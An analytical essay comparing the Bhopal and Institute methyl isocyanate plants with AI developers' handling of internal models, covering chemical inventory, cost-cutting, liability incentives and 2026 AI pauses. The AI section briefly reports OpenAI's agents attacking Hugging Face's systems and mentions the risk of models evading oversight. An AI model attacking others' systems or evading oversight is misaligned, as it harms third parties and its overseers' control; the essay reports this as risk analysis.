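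DuPont, another American chemical company, kept using MIC but stopped storing it. It had been buying MIC from the Institute plant until restrictions after Bhopal ended those shipments. In 1985 it began making its own at La Porte, Texas. Its process combines monomethylamine with carbon monoxide and then oxidises the product to MIC gas and water. Because MIC reacts with water, the gas must be used in the next step almost immediately, and the plant never contains more than a few pounds of it.

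A patent on the underlying chemistry dates from September 1984, three months before the disaster. DuPont's method required much more capital than UCC's, according to Tyabji, and the loss of its supply persuaded DuPont to build it.

Smaller tanks are the simplest change. Ayres and Rohatgi say that Bhopal's tanks should have been smaller or its scrubber much larger, and that drums would have been much safer than either because workers could have cooled them with water from outside. The concrete around tank E610 made it impossible to cool the tank this way. Forty-one tonnes would have filled a little over 200 ordinary drums, and a runaway reaction in one drum would have released less than 200 kilograms. But workers would have had to connect and disconnect the drums one by one, risking a leak each time.

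Reducing the stock can also move the danger elsewhere. A plant with little storage has to stop and start more often, and accidents are most likely at those times. A plant that buys its chemicals needs more frequent deliveries, which pass through towns whose emergency services may be less prepared. Between 1989 and 1991 Rhône-Poulenc considered giving each of Institute's four pesticide lines its own MIC generator. Each line would have held less MIC, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company decided against it.

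### The 2012 assessment

In 2008, an explosion at the plant in Institute, West Virginia, then owned by Bayer CropScience, threw debris at the shield around an MIC tank. Congress then directed the US Chemical Safety Board to commission the National Research Council's study. The Board asked whether Bayer could eliminate MIC or use less of it, and at what cost.

The committee could answer only part of that question. A full analysis of one alternative usually costs several million dollars, according to the National Research Council's *Technical Summary* (2012), and Bayer announced partway through the study that it would stop making MIC. The committee therefore considered only options that Bayer and earlier owners had already examined, using company files that ranged from detailed typed analyses to undated, unsigned handwritten notes.

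Bayer had identified 29 ways of making MIC and looked closely at four. All four produce MIC as a gas, but Institute's pesticide units used it as a liquid, and nobody had run any of the four processes at Institute's scale.

| Process | Starting materials | Attraction | Obstacle at Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Monomethylamine, carbon monoxide, oxygen | Almost no MIC present at any time | Impurities, especially at start-up |
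| Cyanate | Sodium or potassium cyanate, dimethyl sulfate | Output can follow batch production | About 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC; very many reactors |
| Diphenylcarbonate | Diphenylcarbonate, dimethylurea | Simple, with no phosgene or chlorine as an input | Dimethylurea not readily available in the United States |
| Enichem | Diphenylcarbonate, monomethylamine | Possible without phosgene | Run only at less than 5% of Institute's scale |

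Purity mattered most for aldicarb, another pesticide made from MIC. Aldicarb is highly toxic as sold, and Bayer bound it to grains of gypsum to reduce the dust that farm workers might breathe. Impure MIC could spoil that coating and increase the dust. UCC's process made the purest MIC but required storing it, so switching to a process without storage to protect the plant's neighbours might have exposed more farm workers to aldicarb.

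The National Research Council concluded that no option was best on every count. It also found that neither Bayer nor the earlier owners had fully and systematically assessed inherently safer processes, although Bayer called inherent safety integral to its safety management.

Bayer compared the options in a table that rated their operating cost, waste and complexity as high, medium or low. The table left out how much MIC each option would require the plant to store and how likely a release into the community was. Three yes-or-no questions heavily influenced the choice: whether a process needed new equipment, new research, or a new pesticide registration from the Environmental Protection Agency. All four alternatives needed all three, while the existing process needed none. Re-registration alone could have made Bayer lose a growing season's sales and some of its customers for good.

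A company that counts only its own losses will also undervalue the safety benefit of a smaller tank. In the National Research Council's example, an accident that would cost the firm $50 million has a 3% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $1.5 million a year. Halving that chance is worth up to $750,000 a year to the firm. Such a company counts injuries to neighbours only if courts or regulators make it pay for them.

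The committee suggested that companies make such comparisons with multi-attribute utility theory. In its simplest form, this gives each option a score

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Each *u* rates the option on one outcome, such as cost, waste water or tonnes of MIC stored, and each *w* is that outcome's weight. Shareholders and neighbours would choose different weights, and the method requires them to state how their weights differ. It doesn't help if someone leaves out the storage term, as in Bayer's table.

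### The end of MIC at Institute

In August 2009 Bayer announced a $25 million programme that would reduce its maximum MIC inventory by 80%, from 200,000 to 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes). The cut came partly from dropping two MIC-based pesticides and partly from storing less MIC for the two that remained, according to ISHN's *Bayer vows to reduce inventory of MIC at Institute, W.Va., site* (2009). By the plant's earlier measure, 40,000 pounds was about two days of normal production, but it was still more than two-fifths of what tank E610 held at Bhopal. The National Research Council found no sign that Bayer had weighed the risks of storage against those of more frequent restarts when it chose that limit.

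The new tanks never went into service. In 2010 Bayer agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out aldicarb, and in January 2011 it said it would stop making MIC in 2012. The following month, residents sued to prevent the plant from restarting in the meantime, and a court granted a preliminary injunction. On 18 March 2011 Bayer gave up on restarting, saying it no longer expected to be ready for that year's growing season.

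UCC and its successors stored MIC at Institute for more than 40 years, even though for about 25 of those years DuPont used a safer method that required no storage. Bayer stopped storing it because its products were nearing the end of their commercial life and its neighbours went to court. DuPont's neighbours, by contrast, had accepted its new MIC unit after the company explained the process to them.

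### Models that stay inside the developer

An AI developer can also have a hazardous model that its customers never use. Staff often work with a new model for weeks or months before release, and the developer may decide never to release it.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes the company's pause of an internal model built to work on long tasks. OpenAI had to step in even though the model was not a public product. In September, Engadget reported that OpenAI was withholding another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release but keeping it for further training. OpenAI still had the model after cancelling its release, much as the Bhopal plant still had MIC in its tank after shutting down the MIC unit in October 1984.

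Internal use can also be extensive. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its main internal platform. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Like a chemical plant's inventory, this figure measures how much is present at one time and does not depend on the number of customers.

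The number of agents running is a poor measure of hazard, however. Thirty thousand tonnes of MIC is 30,000 times as much poison as one tonne, but 30,000 agents correcting spelling in a sealed test system may be less dangerous than one agent that can change the company's security settings. A useful AI inventory would have to record how many agents are running, what they can do and which systems they can reach.

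The OpenAI cases also support a more reassuring view. Keeping a model in-house gives the developer time to find faults while it can still switch the model off. Releasing the model sooner to hold less "inventory" would only give more people access to it. UCIL gained no such safety benefit from keeping MIC in a tank for six weeks. Keeping a model in-house provides this benefit only if the developer can contain the model and watches it closely enough to notice a problem.

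### What the law covers before release

Product regulators tend to look at how customers use a product. When the Bhopal tank failed, India's Central Insecticides Board was planning to withdraw approval for both carbaryl and aldicarb. Ayres and Rohatgi point out that its reasons concerned the hazards of using them, not of making them. The withdrawal could have ended MIC production at Bhopal, but only as a side effect. The Seveso III Directive covers unsold intermediates because it applies to dangerous substances present at a site, whether or not anyone sells them.

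The European Union's AI Act (2024) is closer to the product model. Most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, add that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using one model to build the next counts as essential to supplying a product. If it does, much of the internal use at AI companies could fall within the Act.

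California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which gives officials some information about unreleased models. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. The law does not require a developer to get permission before using an unreleased model.

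### Where the comparison breaks down

Reacting MIC to make carbaryl produced a safer chemical, but AI developers have no equivalent step. A released model often has the same or similar parameters as the internal one, plus safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. These safeguards are more like barriers around a hazard than a reaction that uses it up. Aldicarb on gypsum grains is a closer comparison than carbaryl, because the product is still highly toxic and the formulation only makes exposure less likely. Safety inside the developer and safety after release are therefore much less separate for AI than they were for MIC and carbaryl.

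Making insecticide also uses up MIC. The staff at Bhopal could have emptied tank E610 this way, and they were planning to. Running an AI model does not use it up, so the model remains until the developer deletes every copy. A developer that has spent heavily on training has good reason to keep it.

The largest difference is that a model can be copied. At Bhopal, no more than the contents of the tank could escape, so a smaller tank would have reduced the maximum possible harm. Someone who steals a model takes a copy and can make more, and deleting the developer's original would not remove those copies. Each running copy needs computing hardware, which limits how many the developer can run at once, but a thief can use other machines.

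## Cost-cutting at a loss-making plant

Most of the safety barriers on tank E610 were out of action on the night of the accident, and the usual explanation is that the plant was losing money.

UCIL had expanded into a shrinking market. Shrivastava writes in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* that by the time UCIL got its licence to make MIC-based pesticides, malaria was under control and more than 300 small manufacturers were competing with the company. UCIL built the MIC unit, which started up in February 1980, to save money by making its own ingredients. Bad weather and poor harvests then reduced demand further, and pyrethroids, a rival class of insecticides, came onto the market.

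ICMR India's teaching case on Bhopal puts the plant's pesticide output at 2,704 tons in 1981 and 1,657 tons in 1983, a fall of 39%. The plant had a licence to make 5,000 tons a year, so its 1983 output was a third of what the licence allowed. Alexander's TIME article *A Calamity for Union Carbide* also reports that the plant was running at under a third of capacity, with sales down 23% in a year to $17 million. Ayres and Rohatgi put it at barely half of capacity, but they may be measuring capacity differently.

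The plant lost about $4 million a year, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). ICMR India reports a loss of 50 million rupees for the first ten months of 1984, which is about $4.3 million at the exchange rate implied by Shrivastava's figures.

UCC first decided to close the plant. The Indian government wanted to keep the jobs, and after negotiations the company kept the plant open but cut its costs drastically. Under the 1983 "Operation Improvement Program", it laid off workers, did less maintenance and inspected equipment less often. UCC later put the plant up for sale, found no buyer in India, and decided to close it by 31 December 1984.

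### Fewer people, with less training

In 1983 and 1984 UCIL laid off 300 temporary workers, put 150 permanent workers into a pool to fill jobs as needed, and encouraged others to retire early. The physician Ingrid Eckerman gives these figures in the Asian-Pacific Newsletter on Occupational Health and Safety (2006). She also reports that UCIL cut operating shifts from twelve to six and maintenance shifts from six to two. She probably means the number of people on each shift, since ICMR India says the company halved the MIC unit's crews. A few days before the accident, UCIL also abolished the post of maintenance supervisor on the second and third shifts.

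Operators also received less training. The first MIC operators had science degrees or engineering diplomas, and UCC gave them six months of training. Most had resigned by 1982. UCIL replaced them with workers from other plants, who took charge of an operator's position after 14 days of training in the MIC unit. The production supervisor on duty the night of the accident had arrived from one of the company's battery plants a month earlier.

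Cost-cutting directly explains the layoffs but only partly explains the resignations. ICMR India reports that between half and two-thirds of the engineers who had been at the plant since the project stage had left by 1983, many to look for more secure jobs. Eckerman says that they also wanted safer jobs.

### Warnings in 1981 and 1982

The plant's serious accidents began before the 1983 cuts. On 24 December 1981, pressurized liquid sprayed three men who were removing a slip blind from a pipe. One of them, Ashraf Mohammed Khan, died. Managers blamed him for not using his mask properly, while the union blamed a faulty valve.

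Early in 1982 a pump seal failed and exposed about 25 workers to toxic gas. In August, liquid MIC burned a chemical engineer over 30% of his body. In October a pipe joint broke in the MIC unit, burning three workers and exposing 15 others, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin. ICMR India adds that people in nearby neighbourhoods had sore eyes and trouble breathing.

The union put up 6,000 posters around the city, and one of its leaders went on hunger strike at the factory gate. Management banned union meetings inside the plant. Loss Prevention Bulletin says that UCIL sacked the three most active union leaders in 1982, while Eckerman says that it laid off two leaders. She writes that the union then stopped campaigning about the danger to the neighbourhood and concentrated on protecting individual workers.

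In May 1982, three UCC experts visited from the United States and found that leaking valves were fairly common and that workers cleaned filters without first inserting slip blinds. They also thought material from the scrubber could contaminate an MIC tank. A year later, UCIL wrote in an action plan that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. The works manager, J. Mukund, told The Times of India that the plant had made all the improvements the experts called for, but Ayres and Rohatgi consider this claim much too optimistic.

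The French ministry notes that the audit did not object to shutting down the refrigeration. Kenneth Bloch and Briana Jung write in *Learning from Bhopal* that the auditors even complimented the plant on its creative use of non-standard procedures to protect workers. The practices the auditors did criticise predated the harshest cost-cutting, so the 1983 programme cannot have caused them.

### When each safeguard was lost

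The dates below come mainly from the French ministry, Loss Prevention Bulletin and Bloch's articles.

| When | What the plant lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Stainless steel in the vent pipes and valves | Cheaper construction |
| From 1980 | Use of the MIC transfer pumps | Leaking seals |
| January 1982 or June 1984 | Refrigeration | Disputed: leaking pumps or the cost of electricity |
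| After refrigeration stopped | High-temperature alarm | It rang constantly |
| 1983–84 | Operators, maintenance staff and inspections | Cost-cutting programme |
| From about 22 October 1984 | Nitrogen pressure in tank E610 | Probably a leaking vent valve |
| 23 October 1984 | Checks on the scrubber's caustic soda | MIC production had just ended |
| Late November 1984 | Flare | Workers had removed a corroded pipe |
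| Late November 1984 | Maintenance supervisors on two shifts | Cost-cutting |

The evidence that UCIL made cuts to save money is strongest for staff and maintenance. It is weaker for refrigeration than most accounts suggest. Ayres and Rohatgi write that UCIL disconnected the refrigeration "apparently" to save electricity, while *The Crime of Union Carbide*, on the website of a campaign for the survivors, states flatly that the works manager shut it off in June 1984 to cut costs.

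Bloch and Jung give a different date and motive for the refrigeration shutdown. Refrigerating the MIC meant pumping it continuously through a cooler, and on 9 January 1982 the seal on one of those pumps shattered. Three days later, management formally declared that it was shutting the system down, and it then rewrote the safety manuals to match. By their account, the managers gave up refrigeration to protect workers from leaks.

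Loss Prevention Bulletin dates the seal failure to 10 February, which would put it after the shutdown and undermine that explanation. But the French ministry lists leaks in both months, so these may be two separate accidents. The plant may also have stopped relying on refrigeration in 1982 and stopped using it altogether in June 1984, so both motives could have contributed.

### Bloch's chain of causes

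Bloch's explanation of how water reached the tank depends on rusty, blocked vent pipes. He and his co-authors attribute the rust to a cost saving during construction.

1. **Carbon steel.** UCC's design standard required stainless steel for equipment that handled MIC. For the vent pipes and valves, UCIL's engineers used carbon steel to save money. They relied on the nitrogen flow, originally meant to prevent fires, to keep it dry.
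2. **Unreliable pumps.** The plant's MIC pumps had seals that leaked. Bloch and Jung found no record that anyone ever used the pumps meant to send MIC to the pesticide unit.
3. **Nitrogen pressure.** Operators instead raised the tank's pressure from about 2 psi to at least 14 psi. Closing the vent valve to hold that pressure cut off the nitrogen flow through the vent pipes.
4. **Corrosion.** Moist air entered the pipes through the scrubber, and they rusted.
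5. **Solid deposits.** Trimer built up on the rust and stopped valves from closing fully. In the original design a leaking vent valve had no noticeable effect on production, but now it could prevent the staff from moving any MIC at all.
6. **Washing with water.** Workers flushed out the deposits with water. The written procedure required a maintenance crew to insert a slip blind first.

The last step was dangerous even when workers followed the procedure, because inserting or removing a slip blind could expose them to the chemicals. Khan had died doing that job. By December 1984 the night shift had no maintenance crew to do it.

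Bloch and Vaughen point out that each change solved a real problem. Pushing MIC out with nitrogen protected workers from leaking pumps, and washing the pipes kept the plant running.

Most of this chain has little to do with the plant's decline. UCIL chose carbon steel before the plant had made any MIC, and it gave up on the transfer pumps soon after production began in 1980, when output was still rising. A profitable plant would have had the same rusting pipes and the same need to wash them, but it would probably have had a maintenance crew on duty on a Sunday night and operators who knew what water does to MIC. The savings made during the decline therefore help to explain why the washing, a routine but dangerous job, went wrong, but the pipes needed washing because of savings made at the design stage.

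### A model of safety spending

A simple model shows why a firm might spend less on safety as its business fails. Each year the firm chooses its safety spending, *s*, to minimise

*s* + *p*(*s*)(*L* + *V*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of a major accident, which falls as spending rises. *L* is the liability the firm expects to bear, and *V* is the value of continuing to operate, which an accident would destroy. The firm keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar:

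−*p*′(*s*)(*L* + *V*) = 1

Suppose a plant that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of a major accident each year, and each million dollars of safety spending divides that chance by about 2.7. Then *p*(*s*) = 0.1*e*^(−*s*), where *s* is safety spending in millions of dollars. The firm's best choice is *s* = ln[0.1(*L* + *V*)], or zero if that is negative.

| Expected liability *L* | Value of continuing *V* | Safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident |
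|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $200 million | $3.2 million | 0.4% |
| $50 million | $50 million | $2.3 million | 1% |
| $50 million | 0 | $1.6 million | 2% |
| $10 million | 0 | 0 | 10% |

When *V* falls from $200 million to zero, spending halves but the chance of an accident rises fivefold. If the firm also expects to pay little compensation, it spends nothing. The figures are invented, but with any figures a lower *V* means less spending and more risk, as long as each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

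At Bhopal, *V* may have been negative for a time. UCC wanted to close the plant but kept it running after talks with the government, at a loss of about $4 million a year. Taken literally, the model then implies that the end of production would have offset part of an accident's cost to UCC. There is no evidence that anyone at UCC reasoned this way.

A larger problem with the model is whose *V* to use. The plant was worth little to UCC, but UCC was worth a great deal, and an accident at Bhopal put the whole company at risk. Bloch and Jung write that UCC struggled to survive afterwards and sold its remaining business in 1999. A parent company that understood this risk would have spent heavily to keep even a worthless plant safe until it closed.

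The model fits the plant's own managers better. Ayres and Rohatgi explain that headquarters sets financial targets and judges local managers by them. They think UCC almost certainly pressed UCIL to reduce the plant's losses, but that top management probably didn't say how. Such a manager sees the savings in the plant's accounts, but the accounts don't show the risk of ruining the parent company.

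### The $470 million settlement

UCC settled with the Indian government for $470 million in early 1989. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself* reported that insurance would cover about $200 million and a company reserve another $250 million. That left about $20 million to come out of UCC's record 1988 profits of $720 million. The company's share price rose $2 on news of the settlement.

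The $20 million figure understates what UCC paid, because the reserve was also the company's money. After insurance, the settlement cost UCC about $270 million, still far less than most estimates of the harm. Shrivastava puts the compensation victims were seeking in 1985 at $600 million to $1.2 billion. The Indian government originally demanded $3.3 billion, and a campaign group put the full cost at $4.1 billion.

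In the example above, the accident probability a firm accepts is inversely proportional to *L* + *V*. If *V* is zero, a firm that expects to pay $270 million for $1.2 billion of harm will accept a probability about 4.4 times as high as a firm that expects to pay for all of it. Insurance makes this worse unless the insurer charges more for a dangerous plant.

Safety spending depends on the liability that managers expect before an accident, and nobody at Bhopal could have known the 1989 settlement figure. The managers had little reason to expect a higher one. According to the Los Angeles Times article, UCC based its settlement calculations on India's low standard of living, and the Indian courts would have been the obvious place for victims to sue. The settlement is better evidence of what other companies learned from Bhopal than of what UCIL's managers were thinking in 1984.

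### Drift towards the boundary

In the incentive model, someone weighs the chance of an accident against the cost of preventing it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how a plant can become dangerous without anyone making that choice. In his account, an organisation works within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

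Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by looking for cheaper ways of working, and staff try to avoid overload by looking for easier ones. People feel both pressures constantly, and together these move the organisation towards the third boundary, which is hard to see. According to the caption to Rasmussen's diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), behaviour "will very likely migrate" that way when the pressures are strong.

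This account explains the early changes at Bhopal better than the incentive model does. The staff who stopped using the pumps in 1980 were trying to avoid leaks, and none of them had to decide that a higher chance of disaster was acceptable. Falling sales then pushed the plant closer to bankruptcy and left it less room to stay away from the accident boundary. Ayres and Rohatgi add that people tend to treat a long period without a disaster as proof that a system is safe.

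Rasmussen's account fits almost any accident in hindsight, which is its weakness. After an accident, a plant that drifted into unsafe operation over years can look much like one that was badly designed from the start, and Bhopal was partly both.

### Injury rates and company finances

Several studies have tested whether firms short of money become less safe. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt and after unexpected falls in its cash flow, and decrease after unexpected gains. An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between workplaces could not explain the result. Cash-flow shocks had a stronger effect in firms with more debt.

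Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied firms that broke a condition of their loans, which gives the lender more power over how they are run. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just on either side of the violation threshold, which should be alike in other ways. Injuries and illnesses increased in the firms that crossed it. The increase was larger where money was tightest and where the union was less active, and both were true of the Bhopal plant after 1982.

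The most useful study for judging AI developers concerns firms that are doing well. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices that no single mine controls. A price rise gives a mine more money to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. The second effect was larger, so injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose. Shocks that raised only a mine's cash flow reduced injuries.

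The incentive model can include this effect if *c* is the cost of a unit of safety effort, counting lost production. In the numerical example, the firm then accepts an accident probability of *c*/(*L* + *V*). Suppose *L* is $50 million and a boom doubles *V* from $200 million to $400 million but triples *c*. The chance of an accident rises from 0.4% to about 0.7%, even though the firm has more to lose.

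All these studies measure injuries to workers, most of which have nothing to do with major accidents. A change can reduce injuries while making a major accident more likely. Giving up the pumps at Bhopal probably spared some workers from leaks, but it also led to the rust and the water. The studies are good evidence that financial pressure affects safety, but they cannot show how much it changes the chance of a disaster.

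### Competition between AI developers

The leading AI developers are growing fast, so their *V* is high. A developer can also lose money for years and still have a high *V*, as long as investors expect large profits later. The basic model predicts that such firms will spend a lot on safety. The mining study suggests a different danger, that stopping work costs the most when business is good. An AI developer that stops work also falls behind its competitors.

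Anthropic's February 2026 policy change fits the mining study. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

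Developers' actions later that year are evidence on the other side. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, after its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

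These pauses deserve more weight than the wording of a policy, because the companies lost time in a close race. After a fatal accident, Bhopal's managers blamed the victim and carried on. The AI developers did stop, but they did so after something had gone wrong, and the abandoned pledge was meant to make Anthropic stop beforehand. A pause of a few weeks while a main rival is also pausing also sets a company back much less than an indefinite pause while a rival pulls ahead. The evidence so far shows that these companies will stop briefly after an incident, but it leaves open whether either would fall behind to prevent one.

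### What a failing AI developer would look like

Bhopal would be the right comparison only for an AI developer that had a dangerous model and little left to lose. The developer would be running out of money, with no new investors in sight, and losing its experienced engineers. It would be cutting the staff who monitor the model and protect it from theft, while still running it for the remaining customers. It would also expect to pay little for any harm, perhaps because it would be bankrupt before the victims could sue.

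Such a company could delete its copies of the model almost at once, while UCIL had no such easy way to get rid of its MIC. But the model may be the company's most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell it. If there were a buyer, the developer would have good reason to guard the model until the sale, but the buyer might be less careful with it.

The comparison with the Bhopal plant is closest when an AI model is obsolete. Competition can make a model almost worthless within a year or two, but it stays just as capable. It may become less dangerous if people improve their defences in the meantime. Otherwise, its owner is left with a model that is still dangerous but no longer earns enough to pay for its protection.

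A successful company could also cut costs at an operation that is losing money. UCC was solvent in 1984, and only its Bhopal plant was failing. The nearest equivalent in AI may be an old model that a successful developer still runs for a few customers, with a small team whose managers have been told to keep costs down.

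## Two plants of one company: Institute and Bhopal

UCC began making MIC at Institute, West Virginia, in the 1960s, well before UCIL made any at Bhopal. Bhopal's design was similar, but after the disaster UCC insisted that nothing like that could happen at Institute. Critics replied that if Institute was so much safer, the company must have had one standard for Americans and another for Indians. Both arguments depend on how much the plants differed in 1984. The evidence about Bhopal is much better, because investigators examined the plant after the accident.

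### The plants compared

Many of the figures for Institute come from a March 1985 speech by Jackson Browning, UCC's vice-president for health, safety and environmental affairs. N. D. Jayaprakash quotes the speech in *The Crime of Union Carbide 04*, published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors. An earlier part of his series, *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, quotes UCC's own accident report on the state of the Bhopal plant. The Indian chemical engineer J. P. Gupta (2004) lists faults in the plant's design and operation in *Bhopal and the Global Movement on Process Safety*.

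| | Institute | Bhopal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC output | About 20,000 tonnes in 1980 (all US production) | 1,000 tonnes a year at its peak | Documented |
| MIC in stock | Batches of 109 tonnes | 83 tonnes in October 1984 | Documented |
| Materials | Stainless steel | Carbon steel in the vent pipes | Documented for Bhopal; for Institute, only from the early 1990s |
| Instruments | Control-room computer | No computerised warning system; unreliable gauges | Documented, though for Institute only from 1985 |
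| MIC temperature | Usually below 0 °C, never above 5 °C | 15–20 °C | Documented for Bhopal; asserted by UCC for Institute |
| Scrubber capacity | 27 tonnes an hour | 9.5 tonnes an hour at most, and on standby | Asserted for Institute; disputed for Bhopal |
| Flare | Always in operation | Out of service | Documented for Bhopal; asserted for Institute |
| Staffing | An employee alleged poor training in 1985 | MIC crews halved | Documented for Bhopal only |
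| Emergency planning | Joint planning by local industry since the 1950s | Neighbours did not know what the siren meant | Documented |
| Inspection | Company safety survey in 1984 | Company audit in 1982; one safety official for all UCIL's plants | Documented, the last point by Gupta |

The Bhopal plant made at most a twentieth as much methyl isocyanate (MIC) as Union Carbide's American operation but had about three-quarters as much in stock. At these production rates, Bhopal's stock equaled about a month of its output, compared with about two days at Institute.

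Browning's figures may make the Institute plant of 1984 look better than it was. UCC shut its MIC unit there immediately after the disaster and spent $5 million on safety before restarting it in May 1985. According to the National Research Council, this work added capacity for destroying MIC. Browning spoke during the shutdown, so his scrubber figure may describe the improved plant.

No one seriously disputes that the Bhopal plant was in poor condition. The National Research Council quotes another author's judgement that the plant's equipment and procedures were "well below the safety standards" at Institute. It is much less certain how good the Institute plant was.

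### Who set the standards

According to EBSCO, UCC owned 50.9% of UCIL and controlled its management through a division in Hong Kong. UCC had insisted on Bhopal's large MIC tanks. Gupta says headquarters also overruled UCIL's staff on the size of the plant, which was much too big for its market. But UCIL's engineers chose carbon steel for the vent pipes, against UCC's design standard, and local managers shut down the refrigeration.

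UCC therefore had a common standard for materials but did not make its subsidiary follow it. Jayaprakash goes further and calls the contrast proof of "double safety standards" by UCC's management. Browning's speech helps his case because it made Institute sound good, which made Bhopal look worse by comparison, but it doesn't show that anyone in the United States decided Indians should have less protection.

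James Gideon, a safety expert at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Bhopal follow-up at US plants*) that safety varied considerably between plants of the same company, depending on the manager. That accounts for some of the neglect at Bhopal, but a parent company with managerial control is also responsible for noticing a bad manager.

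### The September 1984 survey

On 11 September 1984, twelve weeks before the Bhopal disaster, UCC's managers received an internal safety survey of the MIC unit at Institute. The survey warned that a runaway reaction could cause "catastrophic failure" of a storage tank, and that staff might not respond quickly or effectively enough to prevent it. Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, released the survey in early 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reported.

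The scenario began with cooling water leaking from a condenser into the MIC. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, water had already contaminated MIC this way at Institute, with less serious results.

UCC replied that the danger had never been imminent and that a "simple change in procedures" had removed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, Browning said the company had "no reason to share" the survey with Bhopal because Bhopal did not use the cooling system in question. Bhopal's managers almost certainly never received the survey.

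Whether Bhopal had the same weakness is disputed. *Rethinking Bhopal* traces a similar route on a diagram of the Bhopal plant, from a condenser through a pipe to the storage tanks, and says that the builders worked from Institute's blueprints. But even if Browning was right about the cooling system, the survey's more general warning, that water in an MIC tank could start a reaction faster than the staff could deal with it, applied to both plants. Bhopal's tanks were warmer and less well protected than Institute's.

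Sending the survey might not have prevented the disaster. UCIL already knew about many of the plant's faults from the 1982 audit and had told UCC that it had fixed them or was fixing them. Still, a warning from headquarters about this specific reaction would have given Bhopal's managers a strong reason to use up the MIC sooner or restart the refrigeration.

Changing procedures was also a weak remedy at Institute. The MIC tanks' cooling system continued to use a water-based brine for ten years after the survey. Rhône-Poulenc, which bought the plant in 1986, finished replacing the brine with chloroform in December 1994, according to the National Research Council.

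### "It can't happen here"

In his March 1985 speech, Browning said a disaster like Bhopal "can't happen here." If water entered a tank at Institute, he said, an alarm would alert the operators within an hour. They would turn the refrigeration to full and, if that failed, pump the MIC to the scrubber at 60,000 pounds an hour. The tank's safety valve would not open until four or five hours after the water got in, and even then the scrubber and flare could destroy the gas.

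That left little time to spare. Pumping out a batch of 240,000 pounds (109 tonnes) would take four hours. If the whole batch was in one tank and the alarm took an hour to sound, the operators would finish just as the valve was due to open, or up to an hour later. They would not have had time to wait until after a tea break, as the supervisor at Bhopal did. The scrubber and flare were a second line of defence if they worked.

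UCC also relied on Institute's 18 years of safe operation, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is *q* each year and the years are independent, the chance of 18 years without one is

(1 − *q*)^18

If *q* were 2%, a plant would have a 70% chance of such a record, even though it would average one disaster every 50 years. Even if *q* were 15%, the chance of such a record would be about 5%.

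The Environmental Protection Agency also counted 28 smaller MIC spills at Institute between 1980 and 1984, and estimated that one involved 840 pounds. Browning called that estimate a miscalculation and said none of the other spills were large enough to report. The agency said the spills were not the kind of leak that happened at Bhopal.

### The leak of August 1985

Less than five months after Browning's speech, toxic gas escaped from the Institute plant and drifted over its neighbours. The gas came from aldicarb oxime, not MIC. UCC reacted the two chemicals to make aldicarb, and in May it had moved that work from Georgia to Institute to avoid shipping MIC. The move made transport safer but added a hazardous process to the plant.

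According to Coppock in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, a faulty flow meter let too much oxime into a reactor on 1 August. Engineers moved the mixture to a spare reactor, idle since 1984, without realising that steam was heating its jacket. The solvent gradually boiled off, raising the oxime's concentration from 38% to 81%.

On 7 August operators pumped the mixture out until the vessel seemed empty. About 500 gallons remained in its curved bottom, too low for the level indicators to register. The steam stayed on for four more days. A control-room computer could have shown the rising temperature, but nobody called up the display for a vessel they thought was empty. On the morning of 11 August the temperature reached about 300 °F (149 °C), and the oxime began to decompose, giving off heat. The vessel expelled about 3,800 pounds of material.

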